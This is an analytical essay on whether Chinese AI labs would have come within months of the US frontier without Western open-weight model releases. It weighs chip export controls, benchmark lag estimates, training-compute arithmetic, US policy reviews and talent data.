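# Would Chinese AI Labs Have Reached the Frontier Without Western Open Releases?

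## What was released, what was restricted, and what the question asks

Chinese AI developers were well behind their American rivals at the start of 2023 and a few months behind by the summer of 2026. During that time, Western companies, Meta above all, published trained models that anyone could download, and the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts disagree about whether Chinese labs would have come so close without the published models. Some think Chinese researchers, the open scientific literature and the chips already in the country would have been enough. Others think the chip shortage made a ready-made model, and the instructions for making it, more valuable to Chinese labs than to almost anyone else.

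### How a language model is made

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Suppose a small lab wants a model that helps people with their tax forms. It starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word across trillions of words of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after every batch to make later predictions slightly better. The pretrained model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. If a user asks which form a freelancer needs, it may reply with four more questions about freelancers, because lists of questions are common on the web. In post-training, the lab trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards answers that people or automatic checks score highly, until the model follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools such as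 a calculator.

All of this takes computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8.5 billion seconds to do this, so 2,000 such chips would need about seven weeks. The final run is only part of the compute a lab needs. Before it, the lab does many smaller runs to find out how to structure the model, which text to train it on and how fast to adjust its numbers. The choices the lab keeps make up the recipe.

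The tax lab has some shortcuts. If another developer has published its weights, the lab can download them and go straight to post-training, which saves it the seven weeks and the 2,000 chips. If it has only another developer's recipe, it still has to do the final run but can skip many of the test runs. If a stronger model is available as a paid service, the lab can send it a few hundred thousand tax questions and train its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, also works on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

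Few developers publish everything. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), describes a gradient from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download and modify. Downloadable models seldom include their training data or training code, so an "open" model is usually an open-weight one. It usually comes with a technical report, and these reports vary in how much they disclose.

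### The Western releases

The first very large open releases came in 2022. In May, Meta published OPT and gave the largest version (175 billion parameters) to researchers who applied, along with the engineers' logbook of crashes and restarts. In July, BigScience, an international research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face, published BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. Both were roughly the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had built two years earlier, and neither clearly outperformed it.

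In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a set of models much smaller than GPT-3 but trained on much more text. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. It intended the weights only for approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters and with a licence that allowed commercial use by all but the very largest companies. The French start-up Mistral AI published Mistral 7B that September and the larger Mixtral in December, with almost no conditions on either. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and documented in a long paper covering data, hardware failures and post-training. OpenAI, which had published no language model weights since GPT-2 in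 2019, published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025.

None of these was the best model in the world when it came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reran old models on the benchmarks of their day and set the best result of each era to 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86. By then the closed frontier was GPT-4o, at 95.5. Five months later, the open model DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched it, at 94.1. So the weights of a Western release could not by themselves have brought a Chinese lab to the frontier, though the recipe may have made up some of the difference.

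### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and the new H100. ChatGPT appeared the following month. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers, who had to compete with a product they had not expected when they could no longer freely buy these chips. LLaMA came out four months after the rule.

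Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed its thresholds to cover those chips too, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. In December 2024 the department added limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, relented that summer, and in December announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers. By late 2026 the focus had shifted to rented chips. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres elsewhere in Asia rent capacity to Chinese companies.

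The US government did not restrict the publication of model weights during this period. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models, but it exempted openly published ones, and the administration dropped it that May before it took effect. From 2022 onwards, US law therefore restricted Chinese labs' access to the chips but not to the models that American companies had trained on them and published.

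### How far behind Chinese models have been

Epoch combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Epoch calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score and finding how long ago the best American score was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag ran from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. As of December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI released that April. Epoch excludes the first model from each country, the American LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B, because it considers neither likely to have been at the true frontier. The series therefore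 does not cover the earliest period, when many Chinese labs were building directly on LLaMA.

The 2026 figures are mostly lower, and they vary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short security tasks and simulated company networks to break into, one of which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time of testing, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older in the networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. It cautions that the result cannot be generalized to other skills and does not predict whether open models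 will repeat the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

In the same spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, from mathematics to software engineering, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private. Developers can't train towards a private test as they can towards a public one, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing results, which counts in its favour. However, CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race. The Decoder's *China is falling behind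 in the AI race* raised this point and noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the index of the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one.

A model's ranking also depends on when it is checked. Moonshot AI, another Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. Release dates don't account for the time a finished model spends inside the company. By SemiAnalysis's count, GPT-4 had been ready for 218 days when OpenAI released it, so the lag between two labs' releases can differ a good deal from the lag between the dates they finished their models.

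Some estimates compare benchmark scores instead of measuring the gap in months. In the autumn of 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. Around the same time or a little later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model 65. It suggested that the lag could grow from the three to six months Mozilla had estimated in September to as much as nine, as chip rentals and distillation both became harder. The nine-month figure is a projection that assumes both obstacles persist.

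All the lags in months above are backward lags, which measure how long ago the frontier was where the Chinese leader is today. A forward gap is the time the Chinese leader will need to reach today's frontier. If F(t) is the best American score at date t and C(t) is the best Chinese one, the backward lag L solves F(t − L) = C(t), and the forward gap G solves C(t + G) = F(t). Once the trailing side has caught up with a particular model, both give the same interval. For example, the 14 months that GPT-4 stayed ahead were the forward gap in March 2023 and the backward lag in May 2024. Until the trailing side catches up, G is a forecast, and it is longer than L when the leader has just made a big jump.

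Kimi K3 is an example. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed it about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. The post's trend lines projected that a Chinese model would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027. That is a gap of 11 months, or about eight and a half if one extrapolates from the fastest-improving Chinese labs alone. K3's Epoch-scale score was scaling01's own preliminary calculation, and the Mythos score was converted from Anthropic's version of the index, so the decimals mean little. It seems fairly safe to say that the projected gap is larger than K3's.

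On broad measures, about seven months is a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese labs trailed the frontier for most of the period. Most serious estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months.

### The question in exact form

People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about whether Chinese labs would have reached the frontier without the releases, because the question leaves several things unspecified.

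If "frontier" means the best model anywhere, Chinese labs had not reached it on Epoch's index by the end of 2025, even with every Western release available to them, and K3 held third place for only a matter of weeks. In that sense, there is no arrival at the frontier for the releases to explain. The question is meaningful if reaching the frontier means coming within months of the leader, which Chinese labs did when they might have trailed by years.

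The answer also depends on whether the claim is that Chinese labs could never have reached the frontier without the releases or that they would have reached it later. The first claim requires that the releases supplied something the labs could not have got elsewhere or replaced with any amount of time, money or talent. The second requires only that replacing it would have taken a while. The counterfactual delay is how much later a given lab would have reached a given capability. If the American frontier moves at the same speed either way, the lag without the releases is the observed lag plus this delay. A two-month delay would have turned the observed seven-month lag into nine months, and a one-year delay would have turned it into nineteen. Even small delays matter, because AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before strong hacking tools become freely available. A lab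 that lost half a year in 2023 could have made it up by 2026, or it could have lost its funding and never recovered, so an estimate of the delay has to specify the capability and the date.

The answer also depends on which releases are removed and which labs are considered. Many Chinese developers started from LLaMA, so removing it would take away their starting point. Removing gpt-oss would take away very little, because Alibaba had published a model that scored 145 on Epoch's index eleven days before the larger gpt-oss model, which scored about 140. Z.ai had been releasing its GLM models since March 2021, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded in 2023, when LLaMA was already in circulation. A company that first made its name by adapting Llama would have been delayed differently from one with its own pretraining team.

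The technical report is the least obvious item to classify. Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, on how to balance model size against training data, came without weights and is clearly published research. Meta's long paper on Llama 3.1 came with weights, so it could count as part of the release or as research that Meta could have published anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the paper saved a lab five months of failed experiments and the weights saved it one. Someone who counts the paper as part of the release will say the release saved six months, while someone who counts it as research will say one month and conclude that open releases hardly mattered, even though they agree about what happened. Since Meta wrote the paper to accompany the model, it is more natural to count it with the release and to ask separately what the weights were worth alone.

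The question is how many months later DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai would have reached the level of DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) or Kimi K3 (July 2026) if, from February 2023 onward, no Western developer had published language model weights or the code, reports and logs that went with them. Independent papers, closed American models and US chip rules stay as they were, and OPT and BLOOM remain available because they were released earlier. A narrower version of the question removes the weights but keeps the reports.

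## The case that open releases made little difference

The delay from withholding Western releases would have been short if four premises hold:

1. The know-how was already public. By February 2023, anyone could learn how to build a large language model from papers that owed nothing to Meta's releases.
2. China had enough people who could turn those papers into a working model.
3. Those people had enough chips, both for the final training run and for the experiments that come before it.
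4. Nothing else that a release provides takes long to replace.

If so, a Chinese lab without Western weights would have trained an equivalent model itself and lost only the time this took.

The premises have to hold in the same lab at the same time, and much depends on how many chips the lab has. Meta reported that pretraining the largest Llama 2 took about 1.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. A lab with 2,000 A100s could repeat that run in about five weeks, while a lab with 200 would need almost a year. The released weights are a convenience for the larger lab if its engineers already know how to train such a model, but they are the smaller lab's only realistic way to have one in 2023.

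The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A released model gives a new company something to show customers and investors in its first month, and it comes with tools that thousands of outsiders have already debugged. Strong engineers can build their own model and tools, but a start-up might run out of money before they finish.

People who think the releases mattered little can also point out that they were available to everyone. A lab in India, Brazil or Italy could download Llama as easily as a lab in Beijing, yet none of those countries came within months of the frontier, so something other than the weights must explain why China did. This shows that the releases were not enough on their own, but they may still have helped. A released model could have saved a well-staffed Chinese lab six months while doing little for an understaffed Italian one.

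### Who argues this

Prominent people have defended parts of this argument, but rarely all of it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, comes closest. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said that DeepSeek's problem had always been the embargo on high-end chips, not money. He thought that copying Llama's structure made sense for a company that wanted to launch an app quickly, but not for one that wanted to do original research, as DeepSeek did.

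In the same interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and perhaps twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. A fourfold disadvantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the important know-how was public. But the best foreign labs were closed, so Llama's weights could not have revealed their methods either. Liang's estimate therefore weakens the first premise without showing that open releases would have supplied the missing know-how.

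Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, relies on the second premise. He has repeatedly told American audiences that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He usually says this while arguing that export controls will not hold China back, and Nvidia would profit from looser controls.

Mark Zuckerberg supports the same policy for a different reason. On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, he published a letter defending open models. The South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead* quotes his view that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He argued that America's adversaries are "great at espionage" and that a model fits on a thumb drive. If all models were closed, he thought, only a handful of large companies and America's adversaries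 would have the best ones.

Zuckerberg's argument that theft would have replaced publication seems to assume that Llama's weights were useful to Chinese labs. His letter gives no example of such a theft, and theft seems a poor substitute for publication. A state intelligence service might steal a model and share it with a favoured company, but it would probably not supply every start-up that downloaded Llama. The thieves would also have to steal the documentation, which Meta published at length. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, acknowledged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had profited from open research and open source, and he named Llama as an example.

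The argument that open releases made little difference includes at least two claims. The historical claim is that Chinese labs would have got to the same place at nearly the same time without them. The policy claim is that closing American models would not have been worth it, because China would have obtained them anyway or because closing them would have harmed the US too much. Someone can accept the policy claim and still think the releases saved Chinese labs a year.

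### What the US government concluded

The US government twice examined whether to restrict open-weight models. One examination was a report ordered by President Biden and published on 30 July 2024 by NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. It concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and, according to its *Recommendations*, to keep the option of restricting weights later.

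The agency counted only marginal risks. A risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller models and other technologies, such as search engines. In judging any proposal to restrict weights, the agency counted only the risk that future models would add to that of models already published, because nobody can recall published weights.

The last condition is sensible for a regulator deciding about the next model, but it makes the report a poor guide to whether past releases mattered. Suppose each new Llama would save Chinese labs two months compared with what they could already download. A regulator judging each release separately might allow five in a row because each added little, and the labs would end up ten months ahead of where they would have been without any. The historical question is what would have happened without all the releases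 since February 2023.

The NTIA report lists several ways in which open releases could help China and other "countries of concern". It noted that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. Developers abroad could use them instead of paying to train their own, and spend the savings on products. They could also learn about architecture and training techniques, and get around the chip controls because they would need less hardware to produce a similarly good model. The report says that the amount by which American open models support AI development in these countries "is unknown". It adds that releases could slow down the countries that rely on them, because foreign companies that can use a free American model may not build an industry of their own.

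The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended against restricting open model weights mainly because it lacked evidence. Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says that marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to measure even if one could predict how good future models would be.

The same page collects estimates of how far open models trailed closed ones, which help limit how much the weights could have helped. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI, a company, put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said that Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 after only eight months. That claim seems generous, because Llama 2 scored barely half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo when SemiAnalysis reran the old benchmarks.

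Released weights save a Chinese lab time only if, without any open releases, the lab would have been further behind the frontier than the released model is. If the lab advances at the same speed as the frontier, the weights save it the difference between the two lags. When a model comes out 12 months behind the frontier, a lab that would have been 14 months behind gains two months, and a lab that would have been 24 months behind gains a year.

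The older the released models were, the stronger the case that they mattered little. But nobody has observed M. The lags Epoch measured come from a world in which Chinese labs had the releases, so they already include whatever help the releases gave. Using the observed 14-month lag in the formula gives two months, but this assumes that the releases did not shorten the lag. The formula also leaves out the recipe, which can help even a lab whose own model is already better than the released one.

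The second examination was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the estimated figure for DeepSeek-V3, but did not restrict published weights. The bureau gave three reasons for leaving published weights unrestricted. It knew of no open model above the threshold. It judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less compute and partly because closed developers had unpublished algorithms. It also thought that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now".

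There was also a legal reason for the exemption. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that US export regulations do not cover published software and technology. The exemption is therefore weaker evidence of the bureau's view of Chinese labs than it might seem.

Some of the rule's reasoning supports the case that keeping models closed would not have helped. The bureau left closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations uncontrolled because controls would be ineffective, as people around the world already had copies of such models and foreign developers were making them too. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to smuggle weights that are worse than free ones. Developers could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training to a published model, about six times DeepSeek-V3's total, without making it subject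 to controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that model architectures and supporting code are often public, and that a competitor can otherwise reverse engineer them much more easily than it can train new weights. But it also said that countries of concern could not train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips. If that is right, public know-how makes the weights more important, because they are the part that a lab short of chips cannot produce for itself.

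The rule was never tested, because the Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) had told the law firm's clients to prepare, because the firm expected enough of the rule to survive the change of president. The department said the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Open weights had little to do with the decision. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary process for reviewing AI models, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the process apparently leaves out open-weight models. The outlet guessed that the administration wanted more American open-weight models to compete with China's.

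### Whether China had the people

The second premise has the best data behind it. The usual measure is based on NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which rejects most submissions. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, treated researchers with papers accepted there in 2022 as a sample of roughly the top fifth of the field and recorded where they had studied and where they worked. About 47% had done their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, and 18% had done theirs in the US. In a more recent count in the Hindustan Times (2026), more than half of the researchers were of Chinese origin.

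The share of top AI researchers who work in China is more relevant here than the share who come from China, which people often cite instead. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 28% worked in China and 42% in the US. At most about six in ten of the Chinese-educated researchers (28 out of 47) were therefore at Chinese institutions, and fewer if some of those working in China had studied elsewhere. Among roughly the top 2% of researchers, about 12% worked in China and 57% in the US. The 2022 numbers are more useful than the 2026 ones because they describe the workforce just before Meta released LLaMA. They suggest that China had the world's second-largest pool of strong AI researchers, but far fewer of the very best than the US.

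In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution used public records of publications and affiliations to trace the careers of the more than 200 researchers who wrote five papers DeepSeek had published since January 2024. More than half had never left China to study or work. Roughly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had gone back to China. Liang had described the team behind the earlier DeepSeek-V2 as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, with nobody who had returned from abroad.

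The Hoover study is good evidence that a Chinese company could recruit a strong team from Chinese universities, but weaker evidence that the team did not need Western releases. All five papers came out after LLaMA and Llama 2, and DeepSeek's first large language model closely followed Llama's architecture. Affiliation records show where researchers studied, but not whether they learned to train models by studying a Meta release. A doctoral student in Beijing who spent 2023 adapting LLaMA would count in the study as entirely home-grown.

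Talent also doesn't replace chips when a lab has to find out what works. If two equally good teams each have 50 ideas for improving a recipe, and testing one idea takes 20,000 chip-hours, a team with 2,000 spare chips can test them all in three weeks, while a team with 200 needs about seven months. A published recipe that settles 40 of the 50 questions would save the first team about 17 days and the second more than five months. Better researchers will have better ideas and waste fewer tests, but they still have to run some.

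The Hindustan Times article makes a similar point about China as a whole. It calls much of the country's progress home-grown but says that "brainpower only goes so far", because chips now drive most AI progress and each of the American tech giants has more of them than all its Chinese competitors combined. It also reports that in July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff that the company would not use distillation, because distillation could narrow the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake anyone. He acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result. ByteDance is not short of talent or money, so its case suggests that even a strong Chinese lab loses ground without outside help.

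But ByteDance gave up distillation, not open releases. In the article, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that without distillation, the gap of three to six months between Chinese and American models could almost double. Closed American models would still have been available to distill if Meta had published nothing, so neither ByteDance's experience nor Khan's estimate shows that open releases mattered. They do count against the broader claim that Chinese labs could keep pace with no American help.

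Those who think talent was enough can reasonably argue that, without LLaMA, Chinese engineers would have learned on other released models. OPT, BLOOM and several smaller models were already public, with code, and researchers had published most of LLaMA's components before Meta combined them. Chinese companies had also been training their own large models since 2020. A student who took apart BLOOM instead of LLaMA would have worked with a worse model but learned many of the same skills.

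They can also point to how little compute DeepSeek later needed. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later in December 2024, took about a tenth as many by Epoch's estimate and scored higher in SemiAnalysis's comparison. DeepSeek can't have learned this efficiency from Meta, which hadn't achieved it, so by then the company clearly had skills of its own that went beyond anything in the Western releases.

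This is probably the strongest evidence on their side. It makes it hard to defend the claim that Chinese labs could never have come close to the frontier without Meta, but it is weaker evidence about timing. DeepSeek could use Llama and its documentation from the start, so its position at the end of 2024 doesn't show how long its first year of work would have taken without them.

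## The case that chip limits made released models unusually valuable

People who think the releases mattered a great deal start from the chip shortage. If a release saves a lab H chip-hours and the lab has N chips free for the job, the lab finishes H/N hours sooner, so halving N doubles the time saved. Export controls lower N for Chinese labs without changing H. On this argument, the controls raised the value to China of every American model that anyone could download.

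Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts a similar idea into a formula. The paper is about whether keeping a dangerous model private delays attackers or defenders, but the formula applies to any two groups with different alternatives. Commey assumes that each group would eventually get an equivalent model some other way, with a constant chance of doing so each month. If the yearly rate is λ, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the group still has no equivalent after t years is e^(−λt). A release gives everybody the model at once, so its expected benefit to the group t years later is q·e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to that group.

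Suppose a lab with plenty of chips would need six months on average to match a released model (λ = 2) and a lab with few chips would need two years (λ = 0.5). One year after the release, the release has added 14% of the model's usefulness to the first lab and 61% to the second. With these numbers, the lab with few chips gains more as long as q, the model's usefulness, is at least about 22% as high for it as for the other lab. That condition could fail if it has too few chips to run the model. The rates for different routes to the same capability add together, so if the lab with few chips could also get there by theft or by training on a closed model's answers, its λ would rise and the release would add less. This is only a sketch, because real training projects don't have a constant chance of finishing each month.

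American labs could download Llama too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a shortcut open to everyone leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged unless it gives more help to the labs with less compute. Released weights probably do help those labs more. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI already had a better model and no use for a weaker one, while most Chinese labs had nothing as good.

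### What critics in Congress claimed

The best-known version of the argument came from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta). Her testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 was mostly about Facebook's attempts to enter the Chinese market, but she also said that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing.

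She offered very little evidence for this. When Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, asked whether Llama had something to do with DeepSeek, she replied that it had been "widely reported" that DeepSeek's model was partly based on Llama. She had left the company at the end of 2017, more than five years before the first LLaMA, so she had no inside knowledge of it. She said she had company documents showing that Facebook offered Chinese officials technical help, and that staff had briefed officials on technologies including artificial intelligence from 2015, but those briefings are separate from the open releases.

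In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, her written answers after the hearing, Wynn-Williams (2025) went further and wrote that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both built on Llama and "would not be possible without" it. Her footnote cites an Amazon guide to running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models", which are small Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the answers of its own, much larger model R1. DeepSeek used R1 to improve Llama, which is the opposite of what she needed to show. She also wrote that the Chinese models needed about a tenth of the computing power it takes to run Llama. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that DeepSeek trained a leaner model of its own.

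Her claim is wrong if it means that DeepSeek-V3 contains Llama's weights, because the two models have different structures and the weights from one don't fit in the other. It could still be partly right about what DeepSeek's engineers learned from Llama, whose design their first large model followed closely, but she didn't make that argument. Meta dismissed her book as a mix of old claims and false accusations. After Reuters reported in late 2024 that Chinese military researchers were using Llama, a Meta spokesperson pointed to China's own heavy investment in AI and the many other open models available, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025).

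After the first LLaMA leaked, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had already written to Meta that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They were worried about misuse, such as fraud and harmful content. The day after Wynn-Williams testified, Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg again (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’*, 2025). He accused Meta of briefing Chinese officials on AI and repeated her testimony that the Chinese military had used Meta's technology. He didn't claim in the letter that Llama had saved Chinese labs any compute.

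Other members of Congress came closer to connecting chips with models. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and several colleagues introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems. WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* quotes McCaul's complaint that the department could stop advanced chips from reaching China but lacked clear authority over AI systems. This seems to make the first half of the argument, but he added that the bill would not affect open-source models. Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* instead described the bill as removing legal obstacles to controlling open models, and noted that China was relying heavily on Western ones such as Llama. Either way, the bill gave the department no power over existing systems, according to the House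 Select Committee on the CCP's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), so it could not have restricted any Llama model already published.

The careful versions of the argument come from elsewhere. The NTIA report, for example, warns that open models could offer a way around the chip controls. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* (2026) describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American bans on exporting compute. None of these sources estimates the compute used to train a downloadable model.

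### How much compute a download holds

Training compute depends mainly on how many of a model's weights are active for each token (a word or piece of a word) and how many tokens it trains on. For each token, the chips do about two operations per active weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each weight should change, so training takes roughly 6 × active weights × tokens operations.

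Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses all 405 billion of its weights on every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵, the figure Meta reported. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them, about 37 billion, on each token. With 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, close to Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the elevenfold difference in compute comes from how many weights each model uses per token.

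The companies' chip-hours differ by the same ratio. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100s, and DeepSeek reported 2.788 million on H800s, which calculate just as fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives both figures. The forum's filter rejected the essay as apparently machine-written, so it is a poor source for other claims, but these figures come from the companies. Dividing operations by hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for both. DeepSeek therefore saved chip-hours by doing less arithmetic, without getting noticeably more out of each chip.

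A lab that downloaded Llama 3.1 405B therefore got a model that took 31 million chip-hours to train, and paid only for the bandwidth. That compute would cost about $62 million at two dollars per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own run. The table compares both runs with the chip-hours that labs of different sizes would have in a year if every chip ran constantly. The smallest lab has 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

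| Chips in the lab | Chip-hours in a year | Llama 3.1 405B run, as share of the year | DeepSeek-V3 run, as share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 17.9 million | 172% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 35% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 3.5% | 0.3% |

A lab with 2,048 chips would have needed almost 21 months to repeat Meta's run, while a lab with 100,000 chips would have needed 13 days. The arithmetic is correct, and this is the strongest form of the claim that chip limits made the weights valuable.

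But replacing a model can take less compute than training the original did. The download would have been worth at most 16% of a year's compute to a lab with DeepSeek's skills, which could train a better model with a tenth of the compute, and 172% to a lab that could only copy Meta's method. For a lab of this size, the value of the weights was between these figures and depended mostly on how good its engineers were. The controls made the download more valuable to both kinds of lab, but skill could reduce its value by a factor of ten.

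Neither figure includes the research before the final run. DeepSeek said so about its own figure, and Lawfare describes the $5.5 million that DeepSeek gave for V3 as a marginal cost, which leaves out buying the chips, building a data centre and hiring staff. A lab without the weights would also have had to pay for much of the earlier research.

### Experiments, training data and shared code

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that a developer who publishes its best training settings, or the code it used to clean its data, makes it much easier for others to reproduce the weights. Those details save other labs experiments, which take up most of a lab's compute. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), two Chinese developers with a small fraction of the American leaders' compute, spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to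 Epoch.

Suppose a lab's experiments for a model like DeepSeek-V3 took 8.4 million chip-hours, three times as many as the final run. If another developer's report let the lab skip half of those experiments, it would save 4.2 million chip-hours, which is more than the final run used and equal to 12 weeks on 2,048 chips. So for a lab training its own model, the report could easily be worth more than the weights.

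Epoch gives two reasons to think this saving is limited. First, MiniMax and Zhipu still had those large bills even though many models had been published, so other people's recipes haven't removed the need to experiment. Second, the big American labs also learn from Chinese papers. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows what MiniMax and Zhipu would have spent without the recipes, and it might have been twice as much.

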